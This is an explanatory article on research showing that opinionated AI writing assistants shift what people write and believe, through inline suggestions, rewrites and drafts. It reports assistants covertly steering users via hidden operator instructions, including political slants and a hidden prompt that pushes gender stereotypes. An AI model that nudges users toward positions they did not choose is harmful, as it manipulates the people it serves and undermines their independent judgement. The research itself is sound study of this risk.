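# AI writing assistants and their influence on what writers believe

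## How do writing assistants work, and what does it mean to say that one changed a writer's mind?

An AI writing assistant is a program that writes or edits text for a person. It might finish a sentence in an email, rewrite a clumsy paragraph or turn a few notes into an essay. Nearly all current assistants run on a large language model, a system that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot and found that writing was among the three most common topics and dominated use at work. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists writing among the leading uses of ChatGPT, which now has more than a billion users. Some of what people write with these assistants states an opinion, and experiments since 2023 indicate that an assistant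 that favours one side of an issue can affect both the opinion expressed in the text and the opinion the writer reports afterwards.

Suppose a mother wants to post a comment about standardized testing in schools. Before writing, she would have rated her support at 4 on a scale from 1 (against) to 5 (for). She types "I think these tests are useful because" and stops to think. Her writing assistant shows a suggested ending in grey text after the cursor, "they hold every school to the same standard", and she accepts it. When she next pauses, it suggests a sentence about grades meaning different things in different schools. She hadn't thought of that, but it seems right, so she accepts it too. A week later, she rates her support at 5 in a survey.

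The assistant may have changed her mind, or it may have supplied words for what she already thought. Writing any post on the subject, with or without help, might also have firmed up her view, or she may have talked to a teacher during the week. The mother is invented, but researchers have staged a similar situation. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a 2026 experiment in which people wrote short essays on standardized testing and other issues, some with slanted suggestions, and then rated their stance from 1 to 5.

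### Four forms of help

Flower and Hayes's 1981 model divides writing into planning (finding and ordering ideas, setting goals), translating (turning ideas into sentences) and reviewing (judging and revising the result). A fourth process, monitoring, governs movement between them. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) used this model to sort 109 papers on AI writing support. The model is also convenient for describing which parts of the work a writer keeps and which she hands over to an assistant.

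The mother in the example used inline completion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) built an assistant of this kind for the experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. Whenever the writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the editor sent her text to the model. About a second and a half after the pause, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, request another, or keep typing. She could reject any word, but she had much less control over when a suggestion arrived and which idea it raised. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool. One had started typing fast enough to keep suggestions from interrupting. Others said it took less effort to check whether they agreed with a suggested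 sentence than to think of one. Inline completion therefore affects planning as well as translating.

Rewriting starts from an existing draft. *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (2025) distinguishes editing, which improves grammar, style or structure, from paraphrasing, which puts the same meaning into other words. Students' prompts are often blunter. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) records "Make this sentence better" and "make it shorter and more concise". Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that summarised the ChatGPT usage study, reports that about two-thirds of work-related writing messages ask the chatbot to edit, critique or summarise existing text. The writer has done the planning herself and can compare the two versions. Her control depends on whether she does so and whether she notices small changes, such as a deleted "perhaps".

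When an assistant drafts from notes, the writer supplies a position and the model supplies the prose. How much of the reasoning the model also supplies depends on the notes. In experiments reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote some drafts from the writer's bullet points and others from only a number from 0 to 100 showing how much the writer agreed with a political proposition. Given only a number, the model had to come up with every reason. The writers could then edit the draft until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes in only 23 percent of cases, and most of the changes were small.

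Finally, a writer can talk the matter over with the model, asking for arguments, objections or an outline, and then write every word herself. She still does all the translating, but she hands over part of the planning, because some of the considerations she weighs came from the model.

People mix these forms. In a story-writing study, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 38 percent of requests to the assistant asked for editing, 30 percent for full drafts and 14 percent for opinions or help with the story. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, let 55 people use a chatbot as they liked for an essay on money and happiness. About half of them generated little or none of their text with it, and the rest relied on it heavily.

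Which of the four leaves the most to the writer depends on what the writer cares about. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) distinguishes systems that contribute language directly, which may shift effort and ownership away from the writer, from systems that mainly provide ideas. But among the 15 writers whom Reza and colleagues interviewed, those who write for content, such as academics, most wanted to own the planning, while creative writers most wanted to own the wording. For an opinion piece, the academics' priority seems more relevant, so discussing the arguments with an assistant may affect more of what matters to the writer than having it polish the prose thoroughly.

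### The text, the reader's impression and the attitude

"The assistant changed her opinion" can mean at least three things. Her expressed opinion may have changed, which is the position that readers or an automatic classifier find in her text. Readers' impressions of her may have changed, such as how educated, confident or open to argument they think she is. Or her attitude may have changed, which is the position she reports when asked apart from the text. Researchers measure these separately. For instance, Jakesch and colleagues had 500 judges label sentences as arguing that social media is good or bad for society, and surveyed the writers on the same question after the task.

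A writing assistant can change the opinion a text expresses without changing the writer's attitude. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told language models to improve people's Twitter posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The improved posts leaned in a consistent direction on many topics, for example against atheism. The people who wrote the originals never saw the new versions, so the changes could not have affected their attitudes. If a user published such a version without reading it, her attitude would also stay the same, but she would have published a view she does not quite hold under her own name.

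Readers' impression of a writer can change even if the writer's stance does not. Röttger and colleagues collected two paragraphs from each writer, one that the writer had composed alone and one that an AI model had produced and the writer had been free to edit. They showed each reader a random selection without saying which paragraphs involved AI, so few readers would have seen both paragraphs by the same writer. The odds that readers placed the writer in a higher education bracket were about five times as great with AI. A writer may therefore keep her position on immigration or the health service and still come across as a different sort of person. Röttger and colleagues also acknowledge that readers might judge a text differently if they knew it was AI-generated, so impressions might change even when the wording does not.

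An assistant might change a writer's attitude without changing the text. Science News reports that the shift in the 2026 experiment extended to participants who accepted none of the suggestions. This is close to such a case, but the suggestions may still have influenced what those participants wrote. When Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 logged writing sessions, they found that seeing suggestions on a topic predicted that the topic would appear in the final essay, even after accounting for text accepted directly. In a pure case, a suggestion would appear after the writer had finished a post, and she would dismiss it, publish the post unchanged, and find the argument still in her head the next morning.

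Asking a writer whether a text reflects her opinion doesn't show whether the AI changed that opinion, which is a reason to ask about her attitude separately. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. The model may have put into words what the writer had struggled to say, or the writer may have read a fluent paragraph and adjusted her idea of what she thought.

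### Where a model's leanings come from

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word), picks one, and repeats the process. If the texts it learned from follow "standardized tests are" with criticism more often than with praise, criticism will tend to be the likelier continuation, although nobody chose that. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar leanings in models from different companies and suggest that overlapping training data from the internet may be the reason. Instructions can also make a model favour one side. An assistant's operator can place hidden text before the user's own, and the model continues the whole. Jakesch and colleagues made their assistants favour one position by inserting a request to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society before the participant's text. When participants argued strongly the other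 way, the model's suggestions shifted to their side, so the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the latest sentence. After that, 86 percent of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side, but only 62 percent of its completions of sentences that participants had begun did. Ordinary products also use hidden instructions, sometimes with unintended effects. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that X's feature for explaining posts with the model Grok supplied supporting context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and they traced the difference to a single guideline in X's instructions.

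Training on human feedback is another source of leanings. It relies on a reward function, a rule that scores a system's behaviour and that the system is trained to maximise. For a game, the rule can be as simple as one point for a win. Nobody can write down such a rule for a good paragraph, so developers estimate one from human judgements. Raters see two responses to the same request, A and B, and choose the better. A separate model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score r such that the gap between scores predicts the choice. In the usual formulation, the probability that raters prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean an even chance and a one-point lead for A means about 73 percent. The language model then produces many responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more probable. This reinforces whatever raters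 like, including things that no one set out to teach. Röttger and colleagues think this is the most likely reason that AI drafts made writers seem more confident and more extreme, since raters may favour responses that sound well-informed and sure. However, their studies compared finished models rather than models with and without such training, so the explanation remains an inference.

### Telling influence from coincidence

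Saying that an assistant changed a writer's mind means that the writer would have thought something different without it. Writers' own accounts are not enough to establish this. A film reviewer in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (2022) said that a stream of negative suggestions had "convinced" them, and that the review would otherwise have been more positive. One of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed said, "I can see that I have deviated from my original neutral stance", yet felt free throughout. Neither could know what they would have written or thought without the assistant.

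Experiments make the comparison between groups of writers. Researchers randomly assign some people to write with the assistant and others to a control group that writes without it. Random assignment removes any systematic difference between the groups, although they won't be identical. Strong believers, fast typists and people who talked to a teacher are as likely to land in one group as in the other. Because the control group also writes about the issue, the comparison accounts for any effect of writing itself. But it doesn't separate the effect of having an assistant from the effect of the assistant's slant. Jakesch and colleagues could separate these because they had two assisted groups, with assistants that argued opposite sides.

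Researchers often express the result as an effect size, d, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose 500 people write about standardized testing with a one-sided assistant and 500 write alone. Afterwards, the first group averages 3.2 on the five-point scale and the second 3.0, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in each. Then d = (3.2 − 3.0) / 1.0 = 0.2. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the assisted group score above the control group's average, compared with the 50 percent expected if the assistant had no effect.

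The average would rise by a fifth of a point if everyone moved by that much, but also if 100 of the 500 moved up a full point and the other 400 did not move at all. We therefore cannot tell from the average whether the mother with the two teenagers moved. A small experiment would not detect the effect reliably, because luck matters more in small groups. With 500 people in each group, luck alone typically shifts the difference between the averages by about 0.06. With 50 in each, the shift is about 0.2, as large as the effect itself.

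In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, the opinions in the posts differed from the control group's by 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.58, which gives d = 0.5. For attitudes, d was about 0.2. *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups in Natural Language* cites a review by Gandhi and colleagues, according to which the typical effect in psychology may be no larger than a correlation of 0.10 after correcting for the tendency to publish mainly positive results. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a d of about 0.2, so the attitude shift is of ordinary size. It would be hard to see in any one writer. Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell who worked on several of these experiments, argues that it could still matter if very many people use a model with the same slant, and told Science News that 20,000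 people in Pennsylvania are enough to flip an election. To affect an election, the shift would have to last until polling day, and a survey at the end of a writing session cannot show whether it does.

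## Do people who write with a one-sided assistant change their minds?

On average they do, by a modest amount, at least for the few minutes between finishing a text and answering a survey about it. Most of the evidence comes from a group of researchers centred on Cornell University, who published one experiment in 2023 and two more in 2026. Other teams have tested parts of the result, mainly the assistant's effect on the text.

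### Posts about social media

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Participants saw a mock Reddit page with a post asking whether social media is good for society, and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers wanted a political question that people could discuss without preparation and that few had entrenched views on. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write without help, 508 to write with an assistant that argued for social media, and 491 to write with one that argued against it. Both assistants ran on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable model family, and differed only in their hidden instructions.

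Posts in the control group leaned slightly against social media. The judges labelled 38 percent of the sentences as arguing that it is bad for society, 28 percent as arguing that it is good, and the rest as arguing both or neither. Sentences written with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those in the control group to argue that social media is good, with a 95 percent interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.83 to 2.30. The critical assistant had a nearly identical effect in the other direction, with an interval of 1.79 to 2.24. This shift in expressed opinion corresponds to d = 0.5.

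Most participants, who earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, did at least some of the writing themselves, which makes the result more interesting than if they had just pressed the tab key until they had five sentences. On average, they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, accepted 11.5 percent whole, and wrote the remaining quarter jointly with the model, typically by starting a sentence and letting the assistant finish it. About one participant in four accepted nothing, and one in ten let the model write more than three-quarters of the post.

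Haste did contribute to the effect. Among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, expressed opinion differed from the control group's by 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1. Among those who took four to six minutes, the difference was 0.20, or d = 0.34. However, participants were not assigned writing times, and the assistant affected how long they took. Bhat and colleagues reanalysed the logs and found that people with an assistant spent about 250 seconds on their posts, compared with 269 for people without one. Some of the fast writers with an assistant would therefore have been slower without it, so the fast writers in the two conditions are not quite comparable. But a gap of about 20 seconds is too small to make much difference, and convenience alone cannot easily explain an effect among people who spent five minutes writing five sentences.

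After the writing task, participants answered the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35 percent said it is and 33 percent said it is not. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45 percent said it is. With about 500 people in each group, the 95 percent interval for this ten-point difference is roughly 4 to 16 percentage points. The effect size was 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Any warmth towards technology in general that people felt from using clever software can't explain why those who wrote with the critical assistant became more critical.

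The effect on attitudes was less than half the size of the effect on the text. This would be expected if some participants accepted sentences they did not fully believe, since every accepted sentence counts towards the opinion a post expresses. A researcher who measured only the posts would have overestimated how much the writers' minds had changed.

### Whether participants noticed

Few participants seem to have found fault with their assistant. Among those whose view it supported, only 10 percent denied that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those whose view it contradicted, 30 percent denied this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of the participants who agreed with the assistant thought that it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of those who disagreed with it. Even among participants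 whose view it contradicted, only 15 percent said that the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise.

These figures may overstate how unaware people were of the slant. The first question combined two qualities, so a participant who found the suggestions reasonable but lopsided could not say so. A question about whether an assistant "inspired or changed" someone's argument has the same problem, because a person can take an idea from an assistant without changing her position. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees noticed the slant while writing ("I'm noticing how positive these suggestions seem to be") and knew not to use the suggestions, but accepted a few to see how the tool worked.

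### What people thought beforehand

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinion before the task, because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. Instead, they asked at the end whether participants had believed, before taking part, that social media was good for society. These answers also shifted with the assistant, by 14 percent of a standard deviation. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed by that much at the start. More probably, some participants remembered their old opinion as closer to their new one than it had been. Someone who thought social media harmful, wrote with the favourable assistant and ended up undecided might sincerely recall having been undecided all along.

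This weakens the finer comparisons but not the main result, which compares randomly assigned groups and doesn't depend on knowing anyone's earlier views. For instance, Jakesch and colleagues report that participants who agreed with the model accepted more of its suggestions, but they classified participants by the opinions they recalled having. A participant who accepted many suggestions, moved towards the model's position and then misremembered her original opinion would count as having agreed from the outset. The figures on who noticed the slant use the same classification.

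The solution is to ask people well in advance, so that they can forget their exact answer and feel less bound by it. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell, did this with Jakesch, Naaman and others in the second of two experiments published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The two experiments had 2,582 participants in total. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data, which left them less free to choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

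The second experiment had 1,097 participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the researchers measured opinions weeks before the writing task, then randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, leaned conservative on some topics and liberal on others. On the death penalty, for example, Science News reports that it completed "In my view" with the claim that capital punishment should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Participants with an assistant moved from their earlier positions towards the assistant's. The control group did not, so neither writing an essay nor anything in the news during those weeks can explain the shift.

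Measuring people's opinions beforehand also makes an experiment more sensitive. Most of the variation in what people say about the death penalty comes from what they already thought, and this variation obscures any effect of the assistant. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier answer removes about half of the variance in the later one (0.7² = 0.49), which improves precision about as much as doubling the number of participants.

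The choice of topics also helps test whether the effect found in the 2023 experiment extends to matters on which people hold firm views. Jakesch and colleagues had left this open, because they deliberately picked a question that people were still willing to think over. The death penalty is a much older and more bitter dispute than the merits of social media. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's side across all the topics. But we can't tell from a group average whether the firmest believers moved or whether the movement came from people with no settled view.

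### Reading arguments and writing with them

An assistant that suggests arguments also informs people of them. A participant who had never thought about what standardized tests are for might support them more after learning a good reason to, and a leaflet might have changed her mind just as readily. The first of the 2026 experiments included a comparison group to examine this possibility. All 1,485 participants wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions of about 24 words each from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote without an assistant.

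According to Dolan, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.3, which would be normal for such questions, a shift of 0.45 gives a d of about 0.35 to 0.45. That is around twice the effect on attitudes in the 2023 experiment. The newer model may have produced better arguments, or people may have had weaker views about testing than about social media, which nearly all of them use. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

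The assistant also influenced people more than a list of the same arguments did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that this is partly because the assistant leads people to put the model's viewpoints into their own writing. But it is less clear from the comparison that the writing is responsible. Someone can skim a list in ten seconds and forget most of it before she reaches her second sentence, whereas the assistant's suggestions appear one at a time, where she is already looking, and continue what she has just typed. People with the assistant may have read more of the arguments, or read them when they needed one. Psychologists have several explanations for how writing a view could lead someone to hold it, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to choose between them.

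### Participants who accepted nothing

About 30 percent of the participants with an assistant in the testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words, and Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them too. Williams-Ceci's interpretation is that seeing the suggestions may be enough to cause it. This may be right, but the comparison behind it is not randomized as the main one is, because participants were randomly assigned an assistant but chose whether to use it. Those who ignored every suggestion are therefore a self-selected group, and nobody can identify their counterparts in the control group because that group received no suggestions.

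An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that 30 percent of people are confident writers, who tend to like standardized tests, perhaps because they did well on them. They average 3.4 on the five-point scale and everyone else averages 2.83, so the control group averages 3.0. If confident writers who are given an assistant ignore it and keep their views, they still average 3.4. Compared with the control group, they wrongly appear to have moved 0.4 points towards the assistant's position.

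The comparison could also understate how far the people who accepted no suggestions moved, if they started out further from the assistant's position than the average participant. They may have, since opponents of testing have more reason than supporters to reject suggestions in its favour, and in 2023 people whose recalled views conflicted with the model's did accept fewer suggestions. Earlier measurements like those in the second experiment help, because researchers can compare each person's answer with her previous one. But people who ignore an assistant may also differ from others in how much their opinions drift over a few weeks. A better test would show suggestions to two randomly chosen groups and disable the tab key for one of them. Comparing the group without a working tab key to a control group would show the effect of seeing suggestions when no one can accept them.

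Even this would not isolate the effect of reading, because a writer can take up a suggested idea without accepting the suggested words. In the logs from 2023, Bhat and colleagues found that writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 65 percent higher odds of covering that topic in words they typed themselves. Some of their interviewees took up a suggested topic to argue against it.

### Whether the survey answers were sincere

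Participants in experiments sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. Jakesch and colleagues avoided asking their main attitude question straight after the writing task, and they later asked participants what they thought the study was about. Only about 14 percent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. In the 2026 experiments, the attitude question came alongside several unrelated ones, which further hid the purpose.

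The second experiment provides another check. The researchers told some participants that the assistant was biased, which made the purpose of the study much easier to guess. Participants who wanted to make a good impression would presumably have tried to appear hard to sway, yet this group's answers moved as much as those of people who weren't told. The evidence is indirect, since a few participants might have thought the researchers wanted them to change their answers and done so to please them, but it fits poorly with the idea that people were performing.

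A wish to appear consistent is harder to rule out. Someone who has just written five sentences praising social media might feel awkward saying a few minutes later that it is bad for society, even if she believes it is. Her answer would then reflect the post she had written, and she might go back to her old answer the following week. Unrelated questions separate the post from the survey somewhat, but participants still complete both in one sitting as part of the same study. The most convincing evidence would come from a survey some days later that participants did not connect with the writing task.

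### Warnings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before the task and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift in their views. The researchers had expected the warnings to work, partly because similar measures had helped against misinformation.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots that openly argue with people. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic policy belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT then tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. Without a warning, agreement with the belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned from data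 skewed towards the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, 28 percent less (95 percent interval 16 to 40 percent). *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that brief warnings gave some protection in two experiments where a model tried to raise or lower people's agreement with political statements.

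The content of the warnings may explain the contrast. Science News likens the one in the writing experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, although Naaman's account suggests that it mentioned bias explicitly. DiGiuseppe and Robison also tested a milder message, which said that models have biases that companies try to correct. It did not name a side, and it protected people significantly less than the warnings about the opposing party. People may discount a model's output only if they know which way it leans or feel that it belongs to the other side.

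The format may matter too. In the conversations, people who had received the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. People can argue with a chatbot as they go, but an inline assistant offers half a sentence to accept or ignore, and a writer would have to interrupt her own essay to argue with it. She may also check each suggestion only for falsehoods, which gives her no reason to reject true suggestions that all support the same side. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a run of critical suggestions instead, explaining that they "weren't wrong".

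A third possibility is that the warnings helped a little and the experiment was too small to show it. If the 1,097 participants were divided evenly among a control group, a group with an assistant and no warning, a group told of the bias before writing, and a group told afterward, each group had about 274 people. If the assistant moved people by half a point, a 28 percent reduction would be 0.14 of a point. With a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two groups of that size would typically vary by about 0.09 by chance alone. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the comparison more precise, but the experiment could still fairly often miss a reduction like the one DiGiuseppe and Robison found. The result is strong evidence that the warnings didn't remove most of the effect, but only weak evidence that they didn't remove a quarter of it.

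Even the strongest warning in the chatbot experiment, a photograph of the chatbot's maker beside a politician the user disliked, left nearly three-quarters of the persuasion intact. Ordinary writing assistants don't show users a warning like that.

### Evidence from other teams

No independent team appears to have replicated the effect on attitudes. Jakesch, Bhat, Naaman and Lior Zalmanson worked on both the 2023 and the 2026 papers, and Bhat and colleagues used the 2023 logs and the same writing platform. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) mentions that the original team repeated its first experiment on another topic and again found that the assistants swayed people. This makes it unlikely that the result was a fluke of one sample, but it is less able to rule out a flaw that all the experiments might share, such as a problem with the software, the recruitment or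 the survey wording.

An independent study, *Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026), also found an effect on the text people write. In it, 123 students at a university in Bangladesh each wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student received one of four biographies, in a male or female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a chatbot that had a neutral instruction, and some with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. They worked in a laboratory, where they could not consult other AI tools, and wrote the final text themselves.

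The researchers then used an automatic classifier to measure what share of each plan's sentences described the graduate as independent, ambitious or successful. With the biased chatbot, this share was 24 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 12 points when students wrote alone and 3 points with the neutral chatbot. The difference arose almost entirely because students used less of this language about women. With the biased chatbot, 71 percent of the plans also recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the graduate's sex. Each version of the task had only about 20 students, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the Cornell experiments, which took place in a different country and used a different kind of assistant. The result with the neutral chatbot indicates that the slant, and not merely having a chatbot, widened the gap.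 The experiment did not test whether students thought differently about men and women afterwards.

Some experiments have found no effect. Hossain and colleagues discuss a 2023 experiment by Wambsganss and others in which students wrote peer reviews in German with AI suggestions and showed no increase in gender bias. The suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the students had none to pick up. Baumler and Daumé gave single-word suggestions to people writing stories, and according to Hossain and colleagues, stereotypes persisted in the stories even when the suggestions ran against them. This result is harder to reconcile with a simple account of influence. Single words may be too weak to sway writers, or people may be easier to move towards familiar ideas than away from them. If the second explanation is right, the size of an assistant's influence depends on the position it favours, and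 researchers cannot assume that an effect measured on one topic will carry over to another.

### Stronger slants, longer use and lasting effects

The Cornell assistants were far more partisan than those most people would find in an email program. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to find out whether such influence was possible, and they expected most commercial products to have less definite leanings. A weaker slant would presumably have a weaker effect in a single sitting. But the study's participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, while an office worker may use one every day for years. Small effects might accumulate over that time, or the worker might stop paying attention to the suggestions, or learn to recognise and discount them. Single-session experiments cannot distinguish these outcomes. Research on assistants that haven't been told to take a side is about a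 separate question, since their leanings are often mixed and vary by topic.

The samples limit the conclusions too. About six in ten of the participants in 2023 leaned liberal, and 57 percent had a university degree. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within such a sample, but people who write anonymously for a small fee have little at stake. Someone who signs a letter to the local paper may weigh each suggestion more carefully, but she may also feel more bound by what she has published and adjust her opinion to it.

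Researchers don't yet know how long the shift lasts. In 2023 AIhub reported that the team was studying this question. Three years later, Dolan lists it as a limitation of the new experiments, which measured only short-term effects. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising. They gave this as a reason for considering the experiment harmless, but had no follow-up measurement to support it.

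It would not be hard to measure how much of the shift lasts. After the 2023 experiment, the researchers invited participants from the main study and the pilots back to learn what it had been about, and 1,469 people completed that session. The researchers could have measured how much of the shift remained by asking one question about social media before the explanation. The question has to come first because people who know that an assistant tried to sway them may correct their answers. Researchers who want to follow participants for months must therefore wait that long to explain the experiment. An ethics committee might reasonably accept that delay for opinions about social media but refuse it for opinions about a candidate in the weeks before an election.

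## Why would writing a sentence change what its writer believes?

Psychologists have found that people who argue for a position tend to move towards it, but they have disagreed about the reason since the 1950s. One explanation is that people change their minds to relieve the discomfort of contradicting themselves. If so, an assistant should hardly affect a writer who accepts only sentences she agrees with. Another is that people persuade themselves by looking for arguments on one side, in which case an assistant's suggestion might affect her even when she rejects it.

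### Cognitive dissonance

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had male Stanford students spend an hour on two deliberately dull tasks, one of which was turning 48 pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then offered some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was working for the researchers, that the tasks had been fun. Afterwards, an interviewer asked every student to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to 5 (extremely interesting). Students who had not told anyone the tasks were fun gave an average rating of −0.45. Students paid $20 averaged −0.05, and those paid $1 averaged 1.35.

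Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together. Festinger and Carlsmith suggest that its strength depends on D / (D + C), where D is the total weight of the thoughts that clash with what a person has said, and C is the total weight of those that fit. Suppose the memory of an hour with the pegs weighs 4. If $1 weighs 1 as a reason for lying, the ratio is 4/5, or 0.8. If $20 weighs 12, the ratio is 4/16, or 0.25. The student paid $1 lacks the good excuse that $20 provides, so the easiest way to feel better is to decide that the pegs were not so bad.

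Later researchers mostly varied choice instead of money. They asked people to write an essay against their own view and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Someone who was reminded has less of an excuse for writing the essay, so the theory predicts that she will change her mind more. Writing with an assistant resembles this condition, since nobody has to accept a suggestion.

### A replication in 39 laboratories

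Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this prediction with 4,898 students in 19 countries. They modelled their study on one from 1983 that had found a very large effect (d = 2.40) with only 30 participants. In most laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, and two groups had up to five minutes to write arguments for it. The experimenter told one group to begin, but reminded the other that taking part was voluntary and asked whether they were willing. A third group got the same reminder but wrote about other policies the university might consider. Nearly all the laboratories had asked students about fees at least a week earlier, when average support for a rise was about 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 9.

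The reminder made no difference to students' final views. Support increased by 1.00 point among those who received it and by 0.97 among those who did not. The two groups' ratings after the essay differed by d = −0.03 (95 percent interval from −0.10 to 0.04), so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely. But writing the arguments did matter. Support increased by only 0.47 of a point among students who wrote about other policies, a smaller change than among students who argued for the rise with a free choice (d = 0.31).

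This is not far from the d of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found for attitudes towards social media. A few minutes of arguing for one side can apparently shift attitudes by about that much without any AI. The comparison is rough, because the control group in the social media experiment also wrote about social media, while the replication's control group wrote about something else. Still, it suggests that an assistant might change attitudes simply by getting people to write a more one-sided text than they would have written alone.

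Defenders of dissonance theory object that the students without a reminder did not feel very constrained. They rated their freedom to decline at 4.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.5 for those who argued for the rise after a reminder, so perhaps both groups felt dissonance and changed their minds to relieve it. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply for the replication team that nine earlier studies reported even more felt freedom in the equivalent group, yet the researchers still interpreted their results as supporting the theory. This reply is weaker than it looks, because Sleegers and colleagues also show that earlier experiments had a median of 13.5 people per group, when detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86. Studies that small can't tell us much about when dissonance occurs.

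*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (Pauer and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the replication data to account for how free each student reported feeling. Students who felt freer did change their views more after arguing for the fee rise. However, Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong prior views might have felt less free to write against them and also been harder to persuade.

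The evidence on discomfort is mixed too. Students who argued for the fee rise reported feeling more conflicted while writing than those who wrote about other policies (2.6 compared with 1.9 on a five-point scale). But among students who argued for it after a reminder, the more conflicted ones ended up less favourable to it. Adjusting for conflict also made the estimated effect of writing larger, when it should have shrunk the effect if discomfort had driven the change. Discomfort could still be the explanation, because students rated the fee rise first and their feelings afterwards, so those who had resolved the conflict by changing their minds may have remembered less of it.

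The replication is therefore consistent with a version of the theory in which contradicting oneself is uncomfortable whether or not one chose to do it. For writing assistants, this version predicts the largest shift among people who keep a sentence they disagree with. But they can also say that the software wrote it, an excuse the student paid $1 did not have.

### Inferring an opinion from a text

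The psychologist Daryl Bem argued in the 1960s that people can change their minds in this way without feeling discomfort. He proposed that people often work out what they think by looking at what they have done, much as an observer would, and called this self-perception. In a study published in 1967, he described the experiment with the pegs to people who had not taken part and asked them to guess the students' opinions. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the students' own ratings, because an observer takes praise as more sincere from someone paid $1 than from someone paid $20.

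On this account, the mother from the first example rereads her post, finds two reasons for standardized testing and no reservations, and concludes that she must be a fairly strong supporter. Having felt free to write something else makes her more likely to conclude this. But an observer who knew that software had supplied half the post would discount that half as evidence of her views. Self-perception theory therefore predicts that a writer's opinion will shift more after she types a sentence herself than after she accepts a suggested one, and that highlighting the assistant's words in another colour would reduce the shift.

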